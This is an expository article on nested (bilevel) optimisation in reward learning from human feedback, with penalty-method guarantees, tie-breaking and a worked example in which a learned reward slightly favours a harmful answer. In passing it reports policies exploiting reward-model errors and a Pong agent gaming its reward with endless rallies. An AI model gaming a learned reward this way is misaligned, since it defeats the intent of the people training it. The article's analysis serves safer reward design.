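# Nested optimisation in reward learning and oversight: do approximate inner solutions preserve the intended constraints?

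## What is nested optimisation, and which constraints are at stake?

In nested optimisation, one decision contains another. One party fixes a setting, a second party responds with whatever serves it best under that setting, and the first party looks for the setting that produces the response it prefers. Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation problem. *Bilevel Programming Problems* (Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta, 2025) traces the idea to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in the 1930s modelled markets where one firm announces its output before its rival does. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) lists later applications, including fertiliser policy, border security and the tuning of machine-learning algorithms.

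In AI, reward learning has this structure. Developers often cannot write down a formula for the behaviour they want, so they fit a reward model to human judgements and train a system to score well on it. The outer problem is choosing the reward, and the inner problem is training the system against it. Theorems about this arrangement usually assume that training finds the best possible response. But real training runs stop early, and developers sometimes replace the inner problem with a penalty term or a simpler formula. Whether the designer's requirements still hold after that replacement depends a good deal on which requirements they are.

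### The bilevel problem

Let $x$ be the outer variable (the reward model's parameters, say) and $y$ the inner variable (the policy's parameters). For a given $x$, the inner problem is to maximise an objective $J(x,y)$ over $y$. Write $S(x)$ for the set of all $y$ that achieve the maximum. The bilevel problem is then

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; f(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in X,\quad y\in S(x)=\arg\max_{y'}J(x,y').$$

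Here $f$ is the outer objective, which the designer wants to minimise, and $X$ is the set of settings the designer can choose. The designer controls $y$ only through $x$.

Som and colleagues solve Stackelberg's market as an example, and adding numbers shows the effect of nesting. Suppose the price starts 12 above the unit cost and falls by one for every unit the two firms produce. If the leading firm produces $x$, its rival earns the most by producing $(12-x)/2$. A leader who plans for that reply produces 6, the rival produces 3, and the leader earns 18. If the firms instead take turns, each choosing its best output given the other's latest choice, their outputs settle at 4 each and the leader earns 16. Both firms optimise at every step in both versions, but the leader earns less when they take turns because it treats the rival's output as fixed rather than as a response to its own.

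### Learning a reward from comparisons

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a chatbot, the probability of each reply to a prompt. Its return is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that assigns a score to behaviour and stands in for a reward that nobody can specify directly. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects scores to choices. If $R_x(\sigma)$ is the total score that the reward model with parameters $x$ gives to a stretch of behaviour $\sigma$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ is

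$$P_x(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp R_x(\sigma^1)}{\exp R_x(\sigma^1)+\exp R_x(\sigma^2)}.$$

Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point difference predicts that people choose the higher-scoring behaviour about 73% of the time.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with deep networks on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. A reward network learned to predict their choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy on the predicted reward. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

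Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, express the procedure as a bilevel problem. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) With $\sigma^+$ for the behaviour that the person preferred and $\sigma^-$ for the other, it reads

$$\min_{x,\,y}\;-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma^+,\,\sigma^-\sim\, y}\big[\log P_x(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\in\arg\max_{y'}J(x,y').$$

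The outer level fits the reward to the comparisons, and the inner level maximises the return $J$ under that reward. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) proposed nearly the same formulation at about the same time, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) still starts from it.

The reward parameters enter this problem in two places. They determine how well the reward model predicts a given set of comparisons, and they determine which behaviour the policy learns and therefore which behaviour people compare. Under this formula, a reward is good if it accurately predicts human choices about the behaviour it produces. This is a stricter standard than accuracy on old comparisons. But the outer objective still measures accuracy and does not directly require harmless behaviour, so a designer who wants that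 has to add the requirement.

### What ordinary pipelines do instead

Hardly anyone solves the problem in this form. The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes at once, without any of them waiting for another to finish: the policy trains on the current reward, people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward network trains on all comparisons so far. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the general pattern as a loop in which developers train a policy, collect comparisons of its behaviour, refit the reward and start again. They object that the refitting step treats the comparisons as fixed data, although a different reward would have produced a different policy and hence different comparisons.

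Their algorithm restores the missing effect, and they report that it needs up to 63% fewer samples on simulated control tasks. This result supports accounting for the policy's response, but it is not evidence about exact inner solutions, because the algorithm runs a limited number of policy-gradient steps for each reward and uses the resulting policy.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reverses the nesting, so that the policy leads and the reward model follows by refitting to the policy's output. Plain alternation then drops a different term, which captures how the policy's present outputs affect the next reward model. The paper shows that a policy trained without this term can exploit the reward model's errors, and that refitting on the resulting data can entrench those errors. Which level counts as the outer one is a modelling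 choice. Below, the outer problem is always the choice of the reward, or of whatever else sets the policy's incentives.

The other common departure is to fit the reward once and keep it fixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how this works for language models. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers. They sample pairs of answers from this starting model, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to the choices. Then they train the language model to score well on that reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The fitted reward is the best available approximation to human preferences on the starting model's answers. The argument assumes, plausibly, that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces those preferences exactly. Once training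 changes the policy, a different setting would generally approximate them better, and the usual fitting method will not find it, however many comparisons of the starting model's answers people supply. Ackermann and colleagues propose periodically refitting the reward on the same comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the current policy is more likely to produce than the starting model was. With enough data, this finds the better setting, and it needs no new labels.

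Collecting comparisons only at the start of training does more harm on some tasks than on others. When Christiano and colleagues did this, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a policy whose reward model kept receiving fresh data wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred 71% of the time to those of a policy whose reward model did not. The two methods did about equally well at continuing a text in a given style. Developers have often chosen whichever method was more convenient. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, notes that developers can repeat the reward and policy steps indefinitely, but most of its comparisons came from the models trained on demonstrations.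 According to Gauthier and colleagues, leading pipelines have since moved to refitting the reward model periodically, which keeps the data fresh, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends updating the evaluator alongside the policy for the same reason. With periodic refitting, the reward model and the policy are still trained in turns.

### Three meanings of "the constraint"

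In the optimisation literature, "the constraint" often means exact inner optimality, the condition $y\in S(x)$. A convenient measure of how badly a policy violates it is the inner gap, the amount by which its return falls short of the best return possible under the same reward:

$$\text{inner gap}(x,y)=\max_{y'}J(x,y')-J(x,y).$$

Exact inner optimality means that the inner gap is zero. Penalty methods add a multiple of the gap to the outer objective instead of requiring it to be zero. Exact optimality matters because the designer evaluates each reward by the policy it is supposed to produce, and this evaluation becomes less reliable as the actual policy departs from that one. The condition does not ensure safety by itself, since a policy that is optimal for a bad reward is still a bad policy.

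An outer constraint is a requirement that the designer places on the resulting policy, for instance that harmful answers make up less than 1% of its output. In symbols, it is a condition $G(x,y)\le 0$ in the outer problem. The standard name for an outer condition that depends on the inner variable is a coupling constraint, the term used in *On Coupling Constraints in Pessimistic Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Henke, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2025). The inner training process has no access to this constraint, so the designer can meet it only by finding a reward whose best policy happens to meet it. *Principal-Driven Reward Design and Agent Policy Alignment via Bilevel-RL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes this division of labour, in which a principal specifies the broader goals and constraints of a system while an agent solves its own decision problem. Henke and colleagues point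 out that coupling constraints can also break the set of acceptable settings into disconnected pieces. A designer who adjusts a reward in small steps may therefore be unable to reach a better one without passing through unacceptable ones.

An inner safety constraint sits one level down. The policy has to respect a limit on cost or harm while it maximises reward. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, write the inner problem as

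$$\max_{y}\;J_r(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(x,y)\ge 0,$$

where $J_r$ is the return in reward and $J_c$ the return in a signal that is negative when the policy exceeds its limit. One of their instances is safe alignment from human feedback: the outer level fits a reward model and a cost model to people's preferences, and the inner level maximises the learned reward within a cost budget. Training now takes the limit into account directly. But the limit is only as good as the learned cost model, and where reward and safety conflict, the best policy will typically use up the whole budget.

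Papers on language models sometimes also use the term "KL constraint" for the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In most pipelines this penalty is a term in the inner objective $J$ rather than a limit, so it doesn't belong with any of these three.

### When the inner problem has several best answers

The bilevel problem is ambiguous when $S(x)$ contains more than one policy. If two policies tie for the best return and one of them is harmful, choosing $x$ does not determine which one the designer gets. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) repeats an example from 1987. The outer objective is $x^2+y^2$, and the inner problem minimises $-xy$ with $y$ between 0 and 1. For any positive $x$, the only inner solution is $y=1$. At $x=0$, the inner objective is zero whatever $y$ is, so the outer objective can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

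The usual remedy is to state in advance how ties fall. An optimistic solution assumes that the inner solver picks, among its best answers, the one that is best for the designer. A pessimistic solution assumes that it picks the worst. The designer minimises one of the functions

$$\varphi_o(x)=\min_{y\in S(x)}f(x,y),\qquad \varphi_p(x)=\max_{y\in S(x)}f(x,y).$$

At $x=0$ in the 1987 example, the optimistic value $\varphi_o$ is 0 and the pessimistic value $\varphi_p$ is 1. Outer constraints also have optimistic and pessimistic versions. In the formulation of Henke and colleagues, the constraint must hold for at least one best response in the optimistic version and for every best response in the pessimistic version.

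The formulas above minimise over $x$ and $y$ together, which Som and colleagues call the "standard optimistic" formulation. The bilevel version of preference learning therefore makes the optimistic assumption, even if nobody intended it. A follower in a market might have reasons to choose the leader's preferred option when it is indifferent, but in a training run the starting point, the random seed and the details of the algorithm decide between tied policies. The pessimistic formulation therefore looks like the better default for a safety requirement.

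The pessimistic version is unpopular for technical reasons. Pujara and Sinha observe that it in effect has three levels, because one must also search the inner solutions for the worst. It may also have no solution. Stein and Zemkoho (2026), in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization*, explain that $\varphi_p$ can jump upwards at the point where the minimum ought to be, so that the designer can approach the best value without ever reaching it. They nevertheless think the difficulty is overrated and offer a reformulation that standard solvers can handle. Henke and colleagues prove that, for linear problems, one can convert the pessimistic version into an optimistic one with the same solutions.

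Work on reward learning more often avoids ties by assumption. In PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues consider only inner problems with a unique optimum. Saxena and colleagues don't require uniqueness but assume a rule that selects one optimal policy for each reward. Shen and colleagues prove that a strongly convex regulariser, such as a bonus for randomness in the policy, makes the optimal policy unique when there are finitely many states and actions. This removes the ambiguity, but the resulting policy may not be the one the designer would have chosen.

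### A running example

In an invented example, a model can give answer A, which is harmful, or answer B, which is acceptable. The learned reward is higher for A than for B by a margin $m$, initially 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin means that people chose A in 50.25% of comparisons, as might happen if they mostly failed to notice the harm.

The policy is a single number $q$, the probability of answering B. If B scores zero, the expected reward is $m(1-q)$, so the inner solution depends only on the sign of $m$. The best policy always answers A when $m$ is positive and always answers B when $m$ is negative. When $m=0$, every policy is equally good. A lead of half a percentage point in the comparisons, 50.25% against 49.75%, is enough to produce the harmful answer every time.

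The designer can adjust the margin and wants to minimise

$$f=-q+5000\,(m-0.01)^2.$$

The first term favours the acceptable answer. The second penalises the designer for moving the reward away from what the comparisons support. Chakraborty and colleagues use an objective of the same form in PARL, with one term that evaluates the resulting policy and another that depends only on the reward parameters.

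| Margin $m$ | Best policy | $q$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | always A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | always A | 0 | 0.405 |
| 0 | any | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to −0.5 |
| −0.0001 | always B | 1 | −0.490 |
| −0.001 | always B | 1 | −0.395 |

With a positive margin, the designer's best result is $f=0$, which comes from leaving the reward unchanged. With a negative margin, $q$ is 1 and $f$ equals $-1+5000(m-0.01)^2$, which is always above −0.5 and approaches it as $m$ rises towards zero. At $m=0$ the second term is 0.5, so $f$ is exactly −0.5 if the policy always answers B. The exact optimistic solution is therefore $m=0$, $q=1$, $f=-0.5$.

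This solution depends entirely on how the policy breaks a tie. At $m=0$, always answering A is equally optimal for the policy but gives $f=0.5$. A small bonus for randomness would make the policy split evenly between A and B, which gives $f=0$. The pessimistic problem has no solution, because its best value, −0.5, is a limit that no margin attains. A cautious designer would choose a margin such as $m=-0.001$, which makes B strictly better for the policy, with a loss of 0.105 for that certainty.

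The example also shows that a requirement's effect depends on whether it is an outer or an inner constraint. Suppose the designer requires $q\ge 0.9$. As an outer constraint, this rules out every positive margin, since the best policy would then never answer B. At $m=0$ the constraint is satisfied under the optimistic reading and violated under the pessimistic one. If the requirement is instead an inner safety constraint, the designer can keep the original margin of 0.01. The best policy that satisfies it has $q=0.9$, and $f$ falls to −0.9, well below what any change to the reward could achieve. The harmful answer still appears in one reply out of ten, because its reward is still higher and the constraint allows it up to that rate.

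## What does a penalty method guarantee?

A penalty method puts a price on an inner gap instead of forbidding it. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Write exact inner optimality, $y\in S(x)$, as an equation: inner gap = 0.
2. Drop the equation, and add the gap, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$, to the outer objective.
3. Minimise the sum over the reward and the policy together.

The result is a problem with one level:

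$$\min_{x\in X,\;y}\; f(x,y)+\lambda\Big(\max_{y'}J(x,y')-J(x,y)\Big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much $f$ must fall to offset a given loss of return. With $\lambda=50$, losing 0.01 of return adds a penalty of 0.5, so a policy with that loss is worth choosing if it lowers $f$ by more than 0.5.

The conversion also changes how the policy $y$ is chosen. In the bilevel problem, the designer can influence $y$ only by changing $x$, because training determines $y$ given $x$. The penalised problem lets the search choose $y$ directly, and only the penalty links it to what training would produce. Part of the inner problem remains, because evaluating the penalty requires the best return achievable under the current reward, which practical algorithms estimate by training a reference policy alongside $y$.

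Researchers have used penalties to handle many kinds of constraints. Pujara and Sinha describe a penalty as a term that is zero when a solution satisfies the constraints and positive when it does not. In *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method*, Shen, Xiao and Chen (2023) credit a 1997 paper by Ye and colleagues with the first analysis of how a bilevel problem relates to its penalised version. Shen, Xiao and Chen consider the conditions for that analysis difficult to satisfy, and much of the later work looks for conditions that are easier to meet.

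### The value penalty and the Bellman penalty

Shen and colleagues, whose 2024 paper wrote preference learning as a bilevel problem, offer two penalties for reinforcement learning. The value penalty is the inner gap itself, which is the return that the policy loses compared with the best policy, averaged over starting states. The Bellman penalty is the average over starting states of $\ell(s)$, the return lost compared with acting optimally from the outset when the policy chooses only the first action in state $s$ and an optimal policy chooses every later action.

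A standard identity connects the two. If $s_0, s_1, s_2,\dots$ are the states that the policy visits and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number below 1 that shrinks the weight of each later reward, then

$$\text{Bellman penalty}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s_0)\big],\qquad \text{value penalty}=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s_0)+\gamma\,\ell(s_1)+\gamma^2\ell(s_2)+\dots\big].$$

So the value penalty adds up the policy's losses along its own path, while the Bellman penalty counts only the loss at the start. Suppose there are ten decisions in a row, a run is equally likely to begin at any of them, and a wrong choice costs one point without affecting what follows. A policy that errs only at the last decision has a value penalty of 1 (ignoring discounting), because every run reaches that decision. Its Bellman penalty is 0.1, because only a tenth of runs begin there. With a single decision, as in the running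 example, the two penalties are equal.

The Bellman penalty has the advantage of being strongly convex in the policy when the inner objective includes a strongly convex regulariser of strength $\tau$, such as a bonus for randomness. This means it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point, which is the unique best policy. The value penalty is generally not strongly convex, even with the regulariser. But the Bellman penalty requires estimates of how good each action would be under optimal play, and the guarantee for it below fails without a regulariser.

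### The lemma for the value penalty

The guarantee for the value penalty is stated using two terms. The relaxed problem is the bilevel problem with an inner gap allowed up to some tolerance, instead of required to be zero. An $\varepsilon$-minimiser of a problem is a permitted solution whose objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value.

Shen and colleagues prove that if $|f|$ never exceeds $C/2$ and $\lambda\ge C/\delta$ for some $\delta>0$, then every $\varepsilon$-minimiser of the penalised problem is an $\varepsilon$-minimiser of the relaxed problem for some tolerance of at most $\delta+\varepsilon/\lambda$.

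The proof makes two comparisons. Let $(\hat x,\hat y)$ be the $\varepsilon$-minimiser and $\hat p$ its inner gap. First compare it with the same reward $\hat x$ and an exactly optimal policy $y^*$ for that reward, which pays no penalty:

$$f(\hat x,\hat y)+\lambda\hat p\;\le\; f(\hat x,y^*)+\varepsilon .$$

Two values of $f$ differ by at most $C$, so $\lambda\hat p\le C+\varepsilon$ and hence $\hat p\le\delta+\varepsilon/\lambda$. Now compare it with any pair $(x,y)$ whose inner gap $p$ is at most $\hat p$:

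$$f(\hat x,\hat y)\;\le\; f(x,y)+\lambda(p-\hat p)+\varepsilon\;\le\; f(x,y)+\varepsilon .$$

No pair with an equal or smaller gap improves on $(\hat x,\hat y)$ by more than $\varepsilon$, which is the claim.

The argument assumes very little, so it applies to neural networks, to inner problems with several best policies and to returns with no convenient shape. Its demanding assumption is that we can find an $\varepsilon$-minimiser, a solution whose objective value is within $\varepsilon$ of the global minimum. The problem is usually non-convex, and gradient methods do not guarantee such a solution.

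The bound on $f$ is easy to satisfy in preference learning. If the total scores of clips stay between −5 and 5, the loss on a comparison is at most about 10, so $C$ is about 20 and a tolerance of 0.1 calls for a weight of about 200. That tolerance may not be strict, however, because return is measured in units of the learned reward, and in the running example the harmful answer scores only 0.01 higher than the acceptable one.

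An exact solution of the bilevel problem has a gap of zero, so it is among the pairs that $(\hat x,\hat y)$ has to match in the second comparison. The reported outer value is therefore never more than $\varepsilon$ above the true (optimistic) optimum, but it can be far below. The search selects a policy that suits the outer objective from all those with a small enough gap, and the lemma does not imply that training on $\hat x$ would produce that policy. The relaxed problem thus extends the previous section's optimistic assumption about ties between best policies to policies that are only close to the best.

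### What happens to the running example

In the running example, the learned reward prefers the harmful answer A to the acceptable answer B by a margin $m$, and the policy answers B with probability $q$. For $m\ge 0$, the best policy earns $m$ and the actual policy earns $m(1-q)$, so the inner gap is $mq$ and the penalised objective is

$$-q+5000\,(m-0.01)^2+\lambda mq .$$

The terms containing $q$ add up to $(\lambda m-1)q$. When the margin $m$ is below $1/\lambda$, this sum is lowest at $q=1$, so the search picks a policy that always answers B. At $q=1$, the penalty changes with $m$ at rate $\lambda$, and the term for altering the reward changes at rate $10{,}000\,(m-0.01)$. The two rates cancel at $m=0.01-\lambda/10{,}000$.

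At $\lambda=50$, that gives $m=0.005$ and $q=1$, so $f=-1+0.125=-0.875$. The penalty adds 0.25, for a penalised total of −0.625, which is lower than the −0.5 of the exact solution ($m=0$, $q=1$). But the margin is still positive, so a policy trained to completion on this reward always gives the harmful answer, and $f$ is then +0.125.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Margin returned | Inner gap | $f$ reported | $f$ after full training |
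|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.009 | −0.995 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.875 | 0.125 |
| 90 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.595 | 0.405 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The method returns $q=1$ and the lemma holds in every row. At $\lambda=50$, for instance, no pair with an inner gap of 0.005 or less has an $f$ below −0.875. But the bound on the gap is loose. If the margin stays between 0 and 0.01, $|f|$ is at most 1, so $C=2$ and the lemma limits the gap to 0.04. That excludes no policy in this range, because none can have a gap above 0.01.

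The last column gets worse as the weight rises towards 100, so in this example a partial correction of the reward is worse than none. Each increase makes the reward fit the comparisons less well, but the harmful answer still has the higher reward until the margin reaches zero.

A light penalty leads to a partial correction because the penalty is the only part of the objective that links the reward to the behaviour it would produce. Without it, the search would leave the reward at the value that fits the comparisons best and simply declare the policy to be harmless. Shen and colleagues work out how the value penalty changes with the reward parameters:

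$$\nabla_x\,\text{penalty}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{best policy for }x}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{returned policy}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $r_x(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for the action taken at time $t$. A descent step along this gradient lowers the reward for what an optimal policy would do and raises it for what the returned policy does. In the running example that means less reward for A relative to B, which is the correction the designer wants. The step is proportional to $\lambda$, and it competes with the pull of the comparison data. At a weight of 50, the two balance when the margin is halfway to zero.

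A heavier penalty never takes the margin below zero. Even at $\lambda=1{,}000{,}000$, the method returns $m=0$, where always answering B ties with always answering A. The penalty shrinks with the advantage that training would find over the returned policy, and a tie reduces that advantage to zero. Similarly, a reward that gives every behaviour the same score has an inner gap of zero for every policy, so no penalty weight can discourage it. In preference learning, the comparison data discourage this constant reward because it predicts an even split every time, for a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ per comparison. A designer who wants B to win outright has to require a negative margin explicitly, such as the −0.001 that the cautious designer chose earlier.

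Solving the relaxed problem may be a reasonable goal in itself. *A penalty-type method for relaxed inverse optimal control problems* (2026) points out that small changes in the data can drastically change which inner solutions are best, and follows earlier authors in treating the relaxed problem as a more robust version of the original. The running example has this instability because the best policy flips when the margin changes sign, and allowing near-optimal policies smooths out the jump. However, this robustness is stability under small changes in the problem, and a stable answer can still depend on a policy that training would not produce.

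In *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation*, Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2024) object that the analysis of Shen, Xiao and Chen connects the penalised problem only to the relaxed one, and only close to its minimisers. Their own results connect the penalised problem to the original one, assuming an error bound of the kind discussed in the next section.

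### Exact and inexact penalties

A penalty is exact if there is a finite weight above which the penalised problem has the same solutions as the original. In the running example, the value penalty is exact from $\lambda=100$. This threshold is the steepest rate at which the designer's cost of altering the reward rises. That rate is 100 per unit of margin, reached at the end of the move, and a weight of 100 is enough to offset it.

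The solution under an inexact penalty approaches the original solution as the penalty weight grows, but does not reach it at any finite weight. Shen, Xiao and Chen give an example in which the outer objective is $y$ and the inner problem minimises $y^2$, so the only permitted answer is $y=0$. With weight $\lambda$, the penalised objective $y+\lambda y^2$ is lowest at $y=-1/(2\lambda)$, which is below zero for every finite $\lambda$. The inner gap at that point is $1/(4\lambda^2)$.

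The difference comes from how quickly the gap grows near the inner solution. Moving a small distance $d$ from $y=0$ improves the outer objective by $d$ and adds only $\lambda d^2$ in penalty, so a short enough move always gives a net improvement. If the inner problem minimised $|y|$ instead, the same move would add $\lambda d$, which exceeds the improvement for any $\lambda$ above 1.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds*, prove a general version for convex problems in which the outer variable doesn't alter the inner problem. If the inner gap grows at least in proportion to the distance from the set of inner solutions, the penalty is exact above a finite weight. That weight is the steepest slope of the outer objective divided by the rate at which the gap grows. If the gap is only guaranteed to grow more slowly,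 for example with the square of the distance, their guarantee is only approximate, and greater accuracy requires a larger weight.

In reward learning, the outer variable alters the inner problem, which makes exactness fragile. For a fixed positive margin $m$ in the running example, the inner gap grows at rate $m$ as the policy moves away from A. The penalty forces the returned policy to match the trained one only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1/m$, which is 200 at a margin of 0.005 and 1,000 at 0.001, so no finite weight works for every margin. Shen and colleagues prove new lemmas for a related reason. Earlier penalty theory relies on growth conditions that hold uniformly for all $x$, and as far as they know, the return in reinforcement learning does not satisfy them.

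One way to get an exact penalty is to measure inner suboptimality differently. Shen, Xiao and Chen show that a constant weight suffices when the penalty is the length of the inner gradient rather than its square, provided this length is a convex function of the policy and the inner problem meets a growth condition. *Exact-Penalty Prox-Linear Methods for Bilevel Optimization with $\ell_1$ Lower-Level Gradient Penalty* (2026) uses the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components and proves exactness under its own conditions. Such penalties have a kink at the solution, which makes them exact but also harder to minimise with ordinary gradient descent.

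In practice the gap is itself an estimate. *Approximation and exact penalization in simple bilevel variational problems* (2025) shows that the penalty can still be exact when the inner problem does not depend on the outer variable. For such problems, one finite bound on the required penalty weight covers a whole class of approximations to the gap.

Regularisation usually has the opposite effect and makes the penalty inexact. A bonus for randomness makes the best policy give every action some probability. Around such a policy, the gap is flat at first and then grows quadratically, as in the $y^2$ example. In return, the inner solution is unique, which closes the loophole of ties and constant rewards.

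### How heavy the Bellman penalty has to be

For the Bellman penalty, this quadratic growth is enough to reduce the required weight. Suppose that moving the policy by a distance $d$ changes $f$ by at most $Ld$, where distance counts each state in proportion to its probability as a starting state. Let $d$ be the distance from the returned policy to the unique best policy for the same reward, and $p$ the Bellman penalty. Since the returned policy is at least as good as the best policy in the penalised objective, $\lambda p\le Ld$. Strong convexity gives $p\ge\tau d^2/2$, which means that $d\le\sqrt{2p/\tau}$. Combining the two,

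$$\lambda p\le L\sqrt{2p/\tau}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\le\frac{2L^2}{\tau\lambda^2}.$$

To keep the Bellman penalty below $\delta$, Shen and colleagues require a weight $\lambda\ge L/\sqrt{\tau\delta}$, and they show that this condition covers local as well as global solutions. Making the tolerance $\delta$ a hundred times smaller requires a weight 10 times larger under this condition, compared with 100 times larger under the lemma for the value penalty. The $y^2$ example shows that this rate is the best possible for penalties that grow quadratically, and *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods* (2025) uses the same rate for strongly convex inner problems in general.

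The comparison flatters the Bellman penalty somewhat, because the two tolerances limit different things. A small loss at the start of a run can go with large losses later. The value penalty can exceed the Bellman penalty by a factor of up to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states, the factor is 10,000. Guaranteeing a given inner gap through the Bellman penalty may then require a tolerance 10,000 times smaller and a weight 100 times larger.

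The required weight also depends on the regulariser's strength, $\tau$. Dividing $\tau$ by 100 multiplies the weight by 10. A large $\tau$ keeps the weight low, but it changes the inner problem so that the optimal policy is more random than it would be under the reward alone.

### Local solutions

Training normally finds a local solution at best, meaning a point that no small change improves. With some penalties, a local solution can be far from solving the inner problem. Shen, Xiao and Chen construct a one-variable example where the outer objective is $\sin^2(y-2\pi/3)$ and the inner problem minimises $y^2+2\sin^2 y$. The only inner solution is $y=0$. If the penalty is the square of the inner gradient, then $y=2\pi/3$ is a local solution of the penalised problem at every weight, although its inner gap is about 5.9. The outer objective is at its minimum there and the squared gradient is at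 a local minimum, so increasing $\lambda$ only makes the point harder for descent to leave. The gap has a non-zero slope at this point, and in their experiment descent with the gap as the penalty reaches the right answer.

For the value penalty, Shen and colleagues rule out such traps with a property called gradient dominance. It says that a policy with a large inner gap always has a direction in which its return rises quickly:

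$$\max_{\pi'}\big\langle\nabla_\pi J(x,\pi),\,\pi'-\pi\big\rangle\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)\times\text{inner gap}(x,\pi).$$

The left side is the fastest initial rise in return when the policy $\pi$ moves in a straight line towards another policy $\pi'$. The property holds when the policy is a table with a separate probability for each action in each state.

The lemma as printed in the 2024 conference version has the inverse of this constant, which can't be right. If an agent faces the same decision repeatedly, its return is linear in the policy, so the left side equals the gap and the constant can't exceed 1. But the inverse exceeds 1 whenever the agent gives any weight to the future. The proof in the longer version leads to $(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)$, and a lemma for two-player games in that version states the constant correctly.

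The result on local solutions follows quickly. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two policies. Moving towards another policy changes $f$ at a rate of at most $LD$. At a local solution, no move can raise the return so fast that the saving in penalty outweighs this change, so $\lambda$ times the left side of the inequality is at most $LD$. Therefore

$$\text{inner gap}\;\le\;\frac{LD}{\lambda\,(1-\gamma)\min_s\rho(s)}.$$

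The same comparison, restricted to nearby pairs, shows that the point is a local solution of the relaxed problem with a tolerance equal to its own gap. The printed condition is $\lambda\ge LD/\delta$, but correcting the constant increases the required weight by the factor computed above, which was 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states. A language model has too many possible prompts to list, so the smallest starting probability is practically zero and the bound is useless. The local guarantee also covers only tables of independent probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a neural network's parameters. The guarantee for global solutions does cover networks, but it requires a near-global minimum, which is much more than the local guarantee requires.

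Even where the local guarantee applies, it allows bad outcomes. In the running example at $\lambda=200$, suppose descent starts from the original reward, $m=0.01$, and a policy that always answers A. The terms containing $q$ add up to $(200\times 0.01-1)\,q=q$, so answering B more often makes the penalised objective worse. Changing the margin slightly doesn't help. The starting point is therefore a local solution with an inner gap of zero, as the lemma guarantees, but its policy is the harmful one, with $f=0$ where $-0.5$ is possible. At $\lambda=50$ the same sum is $-q/2$, so descent moves away from A immediately.

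A designer can avoid this trap by starting with a light penalty and increasing it. The returned policy switches to B while the penalty is still light, and the margin then falls from 0.01 to zero as the weight rises to 100. Several methods use increasing weights, mostly for other reasons. *SUN-DSBO* (2026) notes that if a penalty is not exact, the weight has to keep growing for the penalised problem to approximate the original well. Kwon and colleagues increase it gradually because starting with a heavy penalty slows convergence. When an algorithm estimates gradients from samples, a large weight can also multiply the sampling error along with the penalty. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge of large weights.

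## When is a nearly optimal inner solution close to the exact one?

Penalty guarantees limit the inner gap, which measures lost return. A policy can lose little return and still behave very differently from the best one. In the running example, the harmful answer A earns 0.01 more reward than the acceptable answer B. A policy that always answers B therefore has an inner gap of 0.01, although it disagrees with the best policy every time. For any positive margin $m$, a policy that answers B with probability $q$ has a gap of $mq$ and differs from the best policy by $q$. This difference equals the gap divided by $m$, so for a given gap, a smaller margin allows a larger difference in behaviour.

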